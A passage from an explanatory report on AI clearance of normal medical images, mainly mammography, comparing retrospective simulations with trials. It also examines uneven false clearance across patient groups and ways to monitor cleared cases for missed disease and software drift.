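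| Researchers chose the threshold on other data | The AI |
| The mix of cases matches a screening programme | Neither consistently |
| The software is the version that a service would use | Neither consistently, though newer versions tend to be more accurate |

### Old decisions in a new workflow

In a simulation, deferred cases keep the decisions that readers made when the cases were on an ordinary list. Small changes in how readers behave could overturn the result. In the example, the loss of 24 cancers would disappear if readers found 24 of the 84 missed cancers still on their list. The saving in false alarms would disappear if the false alarm rate among the remaining healthy women rose from 4.8% to 6.3%.

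Some simulations reuse decisions that radiologists made on a different type of image. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* tested a workflow in which radiologists would read only a synthetic mammogram, a flat image computed from tomosynthesis data, for low-risk women. The Swedish trial that supplied the data on 14,772 women had no synthetic mammograms, so the researchers used radiologists' readings of ordinary mammograms instead.

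A simulated workflow can also require human decisions that were never made. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing the second reader with an AI in 275,900 cases, which raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. No arbitrator had judged the additional cases, so any result for them depends on an assumption about what an arbitrator would have decided.

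### What produced the gain in the German simulation

Leibig and colleagues used about 1.2 million mammography studies from eight German screening sites. They trained the AI on data from six sites and kept the other two for external testing. The external test set contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Decision referral cleared 63.0% of the examinations in this set.

Clearance alone cannot raise sensitivity, so the radiologist's entire 2.6-point gain must have come from the safety net. Readers can separate the two effects in the published results because the researchers tried several clearance thresholds with the same safety net.

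| External test data | Examinations correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Strictest clearance threshold | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Main result | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Laxest clearance threshold | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

Sensitivity falls by 2.7 points from the strictest threshold to the most lenient. A service that let the AI clear cases but did not adopt the safety net would lose this sensitivity without getting the safety net's benefit.

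The estimate of the safety net's contribution also assumes that radiologists accept every warning. Rejecting a correct warning would lower sensitivity, and rejecting a false one would raise specificity. In PRAIM, which put decision referral into everyday use, radiologists rejected some warnings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

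Using the AI would also change the mix of studies that radiologists read, which could make their past decisions a less reliable guide to their future ones. If the AI clears 63% of examinations and leaves 97% of the cancers for radiologists, cancer becomes 2.6 times as common among the studies they read. Leibig and colleagues note that cancer was about as common among the referred studies as in the whole population, but this can hold only for the studies on which the AI was uncertain. In their proposed workflow, radiologists also read the studies that the AI confidently rates as suspicious, before any warning appears.

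### Cancers that the original readers missed

The only cancers in the German data were those that screening had found. The radiologist's 87.2% is therefore a share of the cancers found by two readers, and the figure for double reading is 100% by definition. This matters because Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use decision referral, which would save 63% of all readings.

Under the simulation's rules, that arrangement could lower the number of cancers detected but not raise it. The safety net helps a single reader by recovering cancers that the other reader found, but two readers already find all of them together. If the AI kept the 97% sensitivity that the researchers set for clearance on their validation data, it would clear 3% of the detected cancers, or about 14 of the 480 in the running example, and neither reader would see them.

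This calculation may understate the AI's benefit, because a real safety net might also find cancers that both readers missed. But the data also make the AI's task easier, because they leave out interval cancers, which are often hard to see, and include normal cases only when a later examination confirmed that the woman was healthy. On the studies where the AI was confident, its area under the curve was 0.982. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, adding interval cancers lowered this measure for both.

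Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) included interval cancers in *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*. They simulated a three-way division on examinations of 114,421 women in the Danish Capital Region from 2014 and 2015. The AI cleared examinations with a score below 5, recalled women with the highest scores, and left the rest to two radiologists.

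| | Double reading | Simulated workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 114,421 | 42,836 (−62.6%) |
| False alarms | 2,107 | 1,578 (−25.1%) |
| Cancers detected, out of 1,118 | 791 (70.8%) | 779 (69.7%) |

The drop of 12 cancers is a net figure. The 1,118 cancers include 327 interval cancers, and the simulation counted an interval cancer as detected if the AI would have recalled it. The workflow must therefore have lost at least 12 of the cancers that readers had found, and more if the AI's recalls added any interval cancers. A service that used AI only to clear cases would not have these added detections to offset its losses.

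Counting interval cancers as AI detections assumes that further tests would have found the tumour at the time, which is sometimes reasonable. AuntMinnie reports that in a simulation from Córdoba, the AI marked a mass in a 66-year-old woman whom every reader had cleared. Four months later, doctors diagnosed a 6 mm invasive cancer at the same spot. In other women, the tumour may have been too small for a biopsy to confirm, in which case the simulation overstates the AI's performance.

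The Danish data also contain 1,473 "long-term" cancers that were diagnosed later still. The published totals show that the study counted these women as healthy. If the AI recalled one of them, the simulation recorded a false alarm, even if tests would have found an early cancer, and this error favours the readers. *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, another simulation, recommends also counting cancers from the next screening round, which makes the AI more likely to be credited with finding missed disease. For a system that only clears cases, counting those cancers would expose more false clearances.

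### Thresholds chosen on the test data and weighted samples

Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) simulated AI triage of Swedish mammograms in *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*. In the simulation, women with the lowest AI scores had no human reading. Women with the highest scores were candidates for a more sensitive test, such as MRI, if two radiologists had passed their mammograms as normal. The AI could have cleared more than 60% of the examinations without missing any cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* specifies that this counts only cancers that radiologists would have detected.

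The researchers tested several cut-offs on the same group of women, and choosing the highest one that missed no cancers tends to overstate the AI's safety. Even if the cut-off had been fixed in advance and the AI had missed none of the 547 women with cancer in the sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. That limit is higher for the cancers radiologists had detected at screening, because there were fewer of them.

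Other studies had less than perfect results at similar clearance rates. Transpara gave low scores to some cancers that readers had found, both in the Swedish study by Lång and colleagues and in AITIC. The products and populations differ, but a service should not assume that the AI will miss no cancers.

The German and Danish simulations handled thresholds more carefully. Leibig and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set, and Lauritzen and colleagues chose the threshold for automatic recall on another group of women from the same institution. This prevents tuning on the test cases but doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work elsewhere. When Leibig and colleagues tested their AI without a radiologist, they set its threshold to give 86% sensitivity on the validation data. Sensitivity was 84.2% for new women from the same sites and 84.6% at the two outside sites.

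Dembrower and colleagues also had to correct for an unrealistic mix of cases. They counted each of the 6,817 healthy women in their sample as about 11 women, so that cancer made up 0.7% of the weighted sample. Weighting makes workload estimates realistic without requiring researchers to analyse every healthy woman's images. On average, it favours neither the AI nor the human readers, but it gives unusual results in a few healthy women more influence.

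Weighting works best when the stored decisions come from ordinary screening, as they did in the German study. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study of 2,652 mammograms, used decisions from experiments in which a quarter of the mammograms showed cancer. Weighting could adjust the results to a normal share of cancer, but the radiologists had made their decisions while reading a very different mix of cases.

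### Córdoba's prediction and the later trial

The Córdoba screening programme produced both a simulation and AITIC, so the simulation can be checked directly against AITIC. *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (Raya-Povedano and colleagues, 2021) used 15,987 examinations from 2015 and 2016. Each woman had both a two-dimensional mammogram and tomosynthesis, and radiologists had read the two independently. The data included 98 cancers detected at screening and 15 interval cancers.

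In the simulation, the AI cleared the least suspicious examinations, and the radiologists' original decisions stood for the rest. The AI also recalled women whom the radiologists had cleared if their examinations were very suspicious. The table compares the changes predicted by the simulation with those in AITIC, which Allegretto reports by type of image.

| | Simulation | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-dimensional mammograms** | | |
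| Readings | −71.5% | −62.1% |
| Cancers detected | Noninferior | +1.6 per 1,000 women |
| Recall rate | −0.9 percentage points | +1.3 percentage points |
| **Tomosynthesis** | | |
| Readings | −72.4% | −65.5% |
| Cancers detected | +0.2 per 1,000 women | Stable |
| Recall rate | −0.7 percentage points | Stable |

The simulation overestimated the clearance rate by seven to nine points. Radiologists had to read 37.9% of the two-dimensional examinations instead of the predicted 28.5%, so a department that had planned its staffing from the simulation would have faced a third more readings than expected. The software had changed from Transpara 1.6 to 1.7, and the women in the trial attended about seven years later than those in the simulation, so it is unclear from the published results what caused the overestimate. The trial's planners had been more cautious. Their hypothesis, registered on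 ClinicalTrials.Veeva, was a reduction of more than 50%, which the trial achieved.

The saving in hours was even less certain. The simulation estimated 568 hours for double reading of tomosynthesis and 156 hours with AI. Both figures equal about 64 seconds per reading, so the researchers assumed that the most suspicious examinations take no longer than average. The Danish team expected that, under its own workflow, highly specialised radiologists might take longer to read high-risk mammograms, according to Health Imaging's *AI-based mammo screening protocol reduces radiologist workload by 62%*.

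The simulation predicted that recalls would fall by 17%, but in AITIC they rose. Standard reading led to about 1,500 recalls, so a 17% fall would have left about 1,250. The AI strategy led to about 1,720.

AI support probably explains much of this gap. The simulation used decisions that radiologists had made without AI, whereas the trial's radiologists saw the AI's output on every deferred examination and knew that it had already removed the low-risk ones. Córdoba has no arbitration, as Elías-Cabot and colleagues explain, so any extra caution by one reader led directly to more recalls.

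AI support also explains why the trial found more cancers on two-dimensional mammograms. In the simulation, additional cancers could come only from automatic recalls, whereas radiologists in the trial looked at the AI's output and decided for themselves. Because of this difference, the mismatch is not purely a failure of simulation. AuntMinnie reports that Raya-Povedano and colleagues had warned that they could not measure how radiologists would perform when reading only the most suspicious 30%.

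For tomosynthesis, the simulation correctly predicted that detection would hardly change. But its total, which rose from 92 to 95 cancers, could hide losses in the same way as the Danish one. If the AI cleared 5.6% of the cancers the readers had found, the same share as in AITIC, it would miss only five of the 92, and a few automatic recalls could offset that loss.

In Denmark, by contrast, false positives fell more in practice than in simulation. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* compares 60,751 women screened before the Capital Region introduced AI with 58,246 screened afterward. The false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, a drop of almost a third, whereas Lauritzen and colleagues had simulated a drop of a quarter. The share of women with a screen-detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

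The region did not adopt the simulated workflow, however. One radiologist still read each low-risk examination, about 70% of the total, and two read each of the others with the AI's marks. Readings fell by only 33.5%. Other changes between the two periods may also have affected the results. Even so, with AI support, radiologists raised more false alarms than before in Córdoba and fewer in Denmark, and a simulation based on stored decisions could not have predicted either change.

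### Where simulations are most reliable

The most dependable result of a simulation is the number of reader-detected cancers that the AI would have cleared. It requires no assumption about how readers will react, because they would not see the cases the AI clears. These missed cancers ranged from 2.2% of all reader-detected cancers in Norway to 10.3% in Sweden with Transpara. Researchers should report this number separately from any cancers that the AI adds through recalls or warnings.

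Simulations can also include far more cancers than a trial. The two German test sets had 4,463, compared with 252 in AITIC. Leibig and colleagues tried 16 combinations of clearance threshold and safety net on the same women, whereas no programme could run 16 separate trials. They also found that sensitivity held up at all eight sites and with equipment from three manufacturers. They excluded images from other manufacturers, 12.3% of the collection, so they did not measure sensitivity on those machines.

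The ethical advantage is just as important, because a simulation exposes no woman to a false clearance. If an AI would have cleared many cancers that readers had found, a service can reject it or tighten the threshold before any patient is at risk. Running the simulation on a hospital's own archive can also reveal that an AI performs poorly on that hospital's cases. Taylor and colleagues describe a breast AI that performed much worse at an outside site until retraining on local data restored most of its accuracy.

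A silent trial tests the parts of a simulation that depend on current images and software. Staff must fix the threshold in advance, and the AI must handle every examination that arrives, including those that researchers might have excluded from a stored collection. In GEMINI, the AI could not read roughly a tenth of the examinations. de Vries and colleagues argue that retrospective studies have limited ability to show how AI would affect clinical practice. A silent trial only partly solves this problem, because readers still work through their ordinary list.

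Paired trials also measure how readers respond to the AI's selection of cases. In AITIC, radiologists read the shortened list, and further tests showed which of their extra recalls were cancer. The trial required 85,370 readings, 36% more than ordinary double reading. It was also open label, so participants and staff knew what was being tested. Radiologists in the AI strategy could therefore rely on every woman also receiving a standard double reading. That protection would disappear once a service let the AI clear examinations alone.

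## Unequal clearance across patient groups

A clearance threshold that looks safe on average can be much less safe for some patient groups. Groups can differ in their clearance rate, and so in how often patients get the AI's result instead of a human reader. They can also differ in their *false clearance rate*, the share of a group's diseased cases that the AI clears, and so in how often their disease is missed.

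A lower clearance rate can be an advantage for patients who prefer to be examined in person. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee's lay members preferred this for a suspicious lesion, although patients interviewed at four NHS sites that used the skin AI DERM were highly satisfied, particularly with how quickly they were assessed. A higher false clearance rate does not benefit anyone in the group.

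### One threshold and two groups

Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 women in the running example belong to group A and 20,000 to group B, and cancer is equally common in both. The AI is worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in group B. At a single threshold, it clears 70% of the healthy women and 5% of the cancers in group A, but 50% of the healthy women and 10% of the cancers in group B. The last two columns show the results if the service gave group B its own threshold, assuming the AI's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

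| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, stricter threshold | Group B, laxer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Women with cancer | 480 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Clearance rate | 69.6% | 49.8% | 35.6% | 69.7% |
| Cancers cleared | 24 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| False clearance rate | 5% | 10% | 5% | 22.5% |

The single threshold equalises neither rate. Women in group B are less likely to get a quick result, and those with cancer are twice as likely to get a wrong one. The programme would report an overall false clearance rate of 6%, which hides the 10% rate in group B. A separate threshold can equalise one of the two rates, but only by widening the gap in the other.

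Even if clearance and false clearance rates were identical in both groups, cleared women would be at higher risk in the group where cancer was more common. If cancer were twice as common in group B as in group A, a cleared woman in group B would be about twice as likely to have it.

### Why groups differ

The simplest cause of unequal clearance is that some groups have more normal images. In the Danish study of ChestLink, the AI correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' chest X-rays, compared with 7.8% of all chest X-rays. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* links this difference to the larger share of normal X-rays among outpatients.

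The same effect can produce different clearance rates across ethnic groups. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) used a large public collection of chest X-rays in which 35% of the images from White patients were labelled as having no finding, compared with 48% of those from other patients. An AI that cleared 28% of normal X-rays in both groups, as ChestLink did in Denmark, would clear about 10% of all X-rays from the first group and 13% from the second. This difference would be harmless if the second group really was healthier, but a warning sign if doctors had overlooked more disease in that group, because the AI would then be scored as correct when it missed the same disease.

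Old scars, previous surgery and ordinary ageing can also make a healthy person's image look unusual and keep it from getting a confidently normal score. These patients get fewer clearances and more false alarms, but not necessarily more missed disease.

Disease is more likely to be missed when something hides its signs. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because both look white. Poor image quality can also hide disease, and RetinaGuard rated blurred retinal photographs as safer than sharp ones. If one group's photographs are blurred more often, as older patients' might be because of cataracts, that group would have more false clearances.

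DERM cannot clear some patients at all because of its exclusions. It does not assess lesions on the palms or soles, which are more common among Black and Asian patients with skin lesions. According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, it is also unsuitable for people with more than three lesions, a limit that older people are more likely to exceed. These patients see a dermatologist instead, so they miss out on a faster result but avoid the risk of being falsely cleared by DERM.

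### When deferral widens the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferring uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between the groups on which an AI performs worst and everyone else, even though deferral might be expected to protect those groups. They tested models on five collections of photographs, text and chest X-rays, chosen because models were known to rely on misleading cues in them. In the X-rays, the models had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients not yet treated.

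As the models deferred more cases, their average accuracy on the remaining ones rose in all five collections. But on celebrity photographs, accuracy fell in the worst-performing group. On a language task, when the model deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

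To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each case a *margin*. Its size is the model's confidence, which is zero when the model rates two answers as equally likely. The margin is positive if the model's answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If the model decides only cases with a confidence of at least *t*, then

accuracy = P(margin ≥ *t*) / [P(margin ≥ *t*) + P(margin ≤ −*t*)]

The result depends on how the margins are distributed within each group. For a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, Jones and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold raises accuracy in any group where the model is right at least half the time before it defers any cases, and lowers accuracy in groups where it starts below half. The table illustrates this for a threshold of *t* = 1 and bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

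| Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases the AI still decides | Wrong AI decisions before deferral, share of group | Wrong AI decisions after deferral, share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 83% | 30% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 60% | 23% |

Deferral reduces the number of wrong AI decisions in every group, including the last, where accuracy falls only because deferral removes a larger share of the correct decisions than of the wrong ones. But the benefit is uneven. The second group has three times as many wrong decisions as the first before deferral and nearly six times as many after it.

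The gap can therefore widen even when every group gains. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong decisions but spread its deferrals evenly across groups. A model can match or beat this hypothetical one in the worst group only if that group has many borderline cases, because the model defers those first. If the error rate is 20% in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, borderline cases must be at least four times as common in the worst group. Models rarely met this condition in simulations, and they are especially unlikely to meet it if their errors in the worst group are confident.

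Accuracy could fall below 50% in these groups because each combined a patient characteristic with a diagnosis. Everyone in the group with fluid and no chest tube had the disease, so accuracy in that group was the AI's sensitivity. Overall accuracy may not reveal such differences when a screening service compares groups such as ethnic minorities or older women. More than 99% of women in each group are healthy, so overall accuracy could be almost identical even if the AI missed a much larger share of the cancers in one group.

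### Age and breast density in mammography

CoDoC's results were more favourable. Dvijotham and colleagues analysed its English results by age and breast density, using the version that defers to the first reader and favours sensitivity, and report that it improved sensitivity, specificity or both in every group. In women over 70, the AI alone had significantly lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms and recovered much of the lost specificity, but did not outperform the reader.

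CoDoC can do this without knowing a woman's age because more of the older women's scores fall within its deferral region. This protects a group only if the AI's scores reflect its weakness on that group. If one group's cancers received the same low scores as healthy women in other groups, CoDoC would clear those cancers. The test included 414 cancers in total, too few to rule out sizeable differences in missed cancers between age bands. Dvijotham and colleagues describe their evidence that CoDoC narrows gaps between groups as preliminary.

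Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that younger women can be the disadvantaged group. Using 5,152 mammography images, they simulated clinicians who were right on 92% of images from women aged 55 or under and 98% of images from older women. They set these rates about three percentage points above the AI's, which implies that the AI was right on roughly 89% and 95%. Denser breasts among the younger women may explain the difference. However, half of the images showed cancer, so these figures cannot predict false clearances in screening. The age group in which an AI performs worse may also differ between programmes.

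### Skin colour and the second-read rule

DERM is the clearest case of a service using different clearance rules for different patients. It can discharge most patients with a benign result on its own, but NICE's *Recommendations* call for a healthcare professional to review its assessments of people with black or brown skin. NHS England advises trusts to keep this review throughout the three-year evidence period, even after they move to autonomous use for everyone else.

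The reason is a lack of data. NICE reports that none of the patients in the DERM-003 study and only 1% of those in DERM-005 had black skin. Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type 1, very pale skin that burns easily, to type 6, the darkest. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, the published report of DERM-003, reports that 2.2% of patients had skin of types 4 to 6. Nobody with type 5 or 6 had skin cancer, so the study provides no evidence about whether DERM detects cancer in the darkest skin.

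Newer company data showed no missed cancers in patients with skin types 5 and 6. NICE's committee took this as a sign that DERM is as accurate in these patients as in those with white skin, but stressed that there were few data. The committee does not say how many cancers the data included, and without that number readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

| Cancers in the data, none missed | Highest false clearance rate consistent with the data (95% bound) |
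|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Collecting enough cases will be slow. Less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. At that rate, a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, 6% of them with cancer, would see at most three such cancers a year and would need about 20 years to reach 59. Urgent referrals across England would include up to about 195 such cancers a year, so trusts could gather the evidence within NICE's three years only if many of them pooled their data.

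The company accepts the rule but does not think DERM needs it. Neil Daly, founder of Skin Analytics, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that DERM is "appropriately regulated" to discharge patients of every skin type. Regulatory approval does not show that DERM is equally accurate for all of them. According to NICE's equality assessment, the company itself advises caution outside skin types 1 to 4, because it has mainly evaluated DERM on those four types.

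NICE also records the company's argument about delay. A third of high-risk skin cancers are on routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to 12 months. The company says that Black and Asian patients are placed there more often because clinicians assess their skin less accurately. This inequality is serious, but it does not count against the second read, because patients on the routine list have not reached the urgent pathway where trusts use DERM. Removing the second read would help them only indirectly, by freeing dermatologists' time.

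The argument does raise doubt about how much the second read protects patients. If clinicians are less accurate on darker skin, they will also be less likely to notice a cancer there that DERM has called benign. Still, they review only patients whom DERM would otherwise discharge, so they can catch some of the cancers it misses without increasing the number missed, though they may also add unnecessary appointments.

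Sending patients with darker skin to a clinician costs trusts little. Skin Analytics says its platform can do this automatically and that these patients typically make up 2–4% of the total. A trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would need 200 to 400 second reads, which would cost £3,400 to £6,800 at the company's price of £17 each. The patients are affected more, because they would have to wait for another opinion, while patients with lighter skin and the same benign result would go home. If second readers overturned 40% to 50% of discharges, as they did at two trusts, 80 to 200 of the patients with darker skin would need a further review by the trust's dermatologists.

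The second read could also improve the evidence. Without it, a trust would learn little about the patients DERM discharged. A clinician who reviewed each of these cases would find some misses, and would find more by judging the photographs before seeing DERM's label. But Skin Analytics describes the rule as guidance that trusts can consider locally, and trusts can also choose not to contribute data, so patients could face the delay without the research that justifies it.

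Trusts also have to decide which patients the rule covers. NICE refers to "black or brown skin", while the company's platform selects Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6, so some people with light brown skin (type 4) may not get a second read. Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin tone with spectrophotometry, which uses reflected light to estimate melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale does.

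### What the remedies cost

A service could give the disadvantaged group a stricter threshold or have people read all of that group's cases. The table shows the reading time each option would require in the two-group example, assuming double reading and one minute per reading.

| Rule for group B | Cancers cleared | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as group A | 12 | – |
| Stricter threshold | 6 | 94 hours |
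| Human readers for every woman | 0 | 332 hours |

Preventing the first six false clearances takes about 16 hours of reading each, and preventing the other six takes about 40 hours each. The readers would not find all of these cancers, so the reading time per cancer found is higher. If the service has no spare readers, it can recover this time only by clearing more women in group A, which shifts some of the missed cancers to that group.

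Setting a separate threshold safely for each group also requires enough diseased cases from that group. The cancers needed to confirm a false clearance rate below 1%, about 300, would all have to come from group B, and the programme in the example would have to screen 250,000 women to find that many. The service must also know which group each patient belongs to when the AI makes its decision. Age is easy to determine, and software can estimate breast density from the image, but records of ethnicity may be missing or wrong.

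Zhang and colleagues avoid this last problem with a system that trains a separate model for each group and learns to choose from the image which ones to rely on. It needs group labels for training but not for use. On photographs of skin lesions, where the groups were men and women, the system sent about 30% of the cases it left to AI to the model for the other sex. This did little harm because each model also worked adequately for the other group. Most of the extra work falls to the developer, who must maintain, monitor and validate another model for every added group. The benefits remain uncertain because the clinicians in the tests were simulated.

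Training the AI differently could reduce the gap at its source. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, a method that trains a model to minimise the error in whichever group has the highest error. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and deferral improved it in all of them. But in the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, group DRO lowered the overall performance score on three of four medical collections. On mammograms, the score fell from 88.3 to 84.4, and a version of the score that penalises differences between age groups fell from 84.2 to 80.5. Developers therefore cannot assume the method will help the group it is meant to protect.

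Collecting more data from under-represented patients is a safer option, but it takes years and requires those patients to share their records. It also will not help when dense tissue completely hides a tumour on a mammogram. In that case, the woman needs a different kind of scan.

Reporting results by group is the least demanding option, requiring mainly staff time and careful handling of sensitive data. For each group, a service should publish the number of patients the AI could not assess, the clearance rate, and the false clearance rate with the number of diseased cases used to calculate it. In the example, this would show group B's 10% false clearance rate, which the programme's overall rate of 6% hides. A service can calculate clearance rates within weeks of starting, but false clearance rates take much longer because it must first find the disease that the AI missed.

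## Finding missed disease among cleared cases

When an AI clears a case alone, no second reader can disagree, so a missed cancer looks the same in the records as a correct normal result. Storey and colleagues could identify 31 clinically significant misses by a chest X-ray AI only because a radiologist had reported every X-ray.

Advice on checking AI often assumes that a radiologist has reported every case. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, sets out two ways to audit an AI that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simpler one, staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged, which reveals false alarms but not missed disease. In the other, software compares the AI's results with radiologists' reports, and radiologists review the disagreements. This finds missed disease, but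 it cannot work for X-rays that the AI cleared, because they have no radiologist's report. A service that clears cases this way must have people read some of them or wait for missed disease to appear later.

### Reading a sample of cleared cases

Suppose an AI clears 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms in a year, and 18 of the cleared women have cancer. If readers audit a random 5% of the cleared mammograms, their sample of 3,000 contains an average of 0.9 cancers and has a 40% chance of containing none. Readers may also miss a cancer in the sample, since cancers with low AI scores are often hard for people to see. If they recall 60% of these cancers, about the share in the US data of Bernstein and colleagues, the audit finds an average of 0.54 cancers a year and finds none in 58% of years.

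An audit of 3,000 cleared women that finds no cancers is weak reassurance, because even if the readers never missed a cancer, that result would be consistent with up to 60 cancers among all the cleared women. The audit is also poor at detecting a serious fault. If the service investigated whenever the audit found at least two cancers in a year, it would investigate in only 48% of years in which a fault tripled false clearances to 54, and in 10% of years without the fault.

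Random samples are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If 1% of the cleared mammograms were too blurred to judge, the sample would include about 30 of them. Services could also pool their audits. Ten services of this size, using the same software at similar thresholds, would together find about five missed cancers a year. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for a single national monitoring system, which could make pooling easier.

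Readers can find more cancers with the same effort if they read the mammograms that only just met the clearance threshold. If cancer is four times as common in the 3,000 mammograms nearest the threshold as in the cleared group overall, those 3,000 would contain 3.6 of the 18 cancers, and readers would find about two. However, this audit cannot find cancers that the AI cleared with high confidence, because their scores lie far from the threshold, and it gives no estimate of the total number of missed cancers. A service that reads the same band of scores every year has in effect adopted a stricter clearance threshold.

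A second AI can check all 60,000 cleared mammograms on the day they are taken and send any it flags as suspicious to readers. If it flags 3% of them, including half of the cancers, readers examine 1,800 mammograms and find about five cancers. A similar review in GEMINI found 11 cancers that double reading had missed. A second AI may be less effective at checking another AI than at checking human readers, because both AIs can miss the same cancers.

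### Waiting for the disease to appear

Cancer registries record diagnoses regardless of how doctors make them. A screening service can find missed cancers by linking registry records to its list of cleared women, without rereading any mammograms, but it has to wait until those cancers are diagnosed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on 115,973 women from five UK screening services, followed for up to 39 months. Besides the cancers detected at the first screen, there were 336 interval cancers, diagnosed between screens, and 789 cancers found at the next screen. If the 18 missed cancers followed the same pattern, about five would appear as interval cancers and 13 would be found at the next screen, three years after the mistake. This is only a rough guide, because many of the later cancers in the study had probably not developed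 by the first screen.

| Check | Cleared mammograms that people read | Cancers found, out of 18 | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% sample | 3,000 | 0.5 | Within weeks |
| The 3,000 nearest the threshold | 3,000 | 2 | Within weeks |
| Second AI, with readers reviewing what it flags | 1,800 | 5 | Within weeks |
| Registry linkage, interval cancers | None | 5 | Up to three years |
| Registry linkage, next screening round | None | Up to 13 more | Three years or later |

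Linkage finds the most cancers but comes too late to help the women concerned, whereas the early checks can still lead to a prompt recall. Linkage also misses cancers in women who do not return for screening, or whom the same AI clears again. A service could reduce these repeat misses by sending women the AI cleared last time to human readers, but it would lose much of the time saved.

Gaps in the records hide further cases. The UK researchers found that local databases could be missing some interval cancers, and they had to add known cases to match nationally reported rates. For chest X-rays, a cancer registry would reveal missed tumours but not missed pneumonia or heart failure.

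Linkage also counts some cancers that no reader could have seen at the time, so radiologists need to review the earlier images. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* ran an AI on the screening mammograms that preceded 461 Swedish interval cancers. A service that clears cases would already have the AI's scores and could ask radiologists whether each cancer had been visible. Mixing in mammograms from healthy women would reduce hindsight bias. Sweden screened women every 18 or 24 months, depending on age, so this evidence would arrive sooner there than in England.

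### Watching for sudden change

The clearance rate is the quickest warning sign and requires no extra reading. If a service screens 2,000 women a week and clears 60% of them, chance alone will usually move the weekly rate by no more than about two percentage points. A larger shift suggests that the images, the patients or the software have changed. The service should also track the distribution of scores for each scanner, because a fault in one machine may not show up in the overall average.

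But neither measure counts missed cancers. If false clearances rose from 18 to 54 a year and nothing else changed, the clearance rate would rise from 60.00% to 60.04%.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a software upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all studies, and a new threshold brought it back to the expected level. In another example, a new version of a tool for measuring lung nodules on CT scans found a different number of nodules than the old version in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter their follow-up.

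Drift can also build up between when the data used to set a threshold are collected and when live use begins. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the researchers set thresholds for two London screening services using images about eight years old. After two weeks of a silent trial, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New scanners probably contributed, since in the older images the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

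The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After they changed the thresholds, the gap was 2.0 points at one service but still 5.3 at the other. The researchers also considered drift hard to detect because results varied so much from week to week.

These breast screening failures were easy to notice because the AI's scores rose. In a service that clears cases, the clearance rate would have fallen and readers would have had more cases to read. A change that lowered the scores, as blurred photographs lowered RetinaGuard's risk estimates, would be more dangerous. The AI would clear more cancers, and managers could mistake the higher clearance rate for better efficiency. A service should therefore investigate an unexpected rise in the clearance rate at least as urgently as a fall.

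### When the AI fails or changes

If the AI gives no valid result, the safe rule is to defer the case to a human reader. Staff must not mistake a missing result for a normal one. In a hypothetical example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer notices bleeding in the brain on a child's scan but assumes the AI will mark it as urgent. The AI is not designed for children, so the scan waits several hours. The hospital then changes its system to move every child's head scan to the top of the list.

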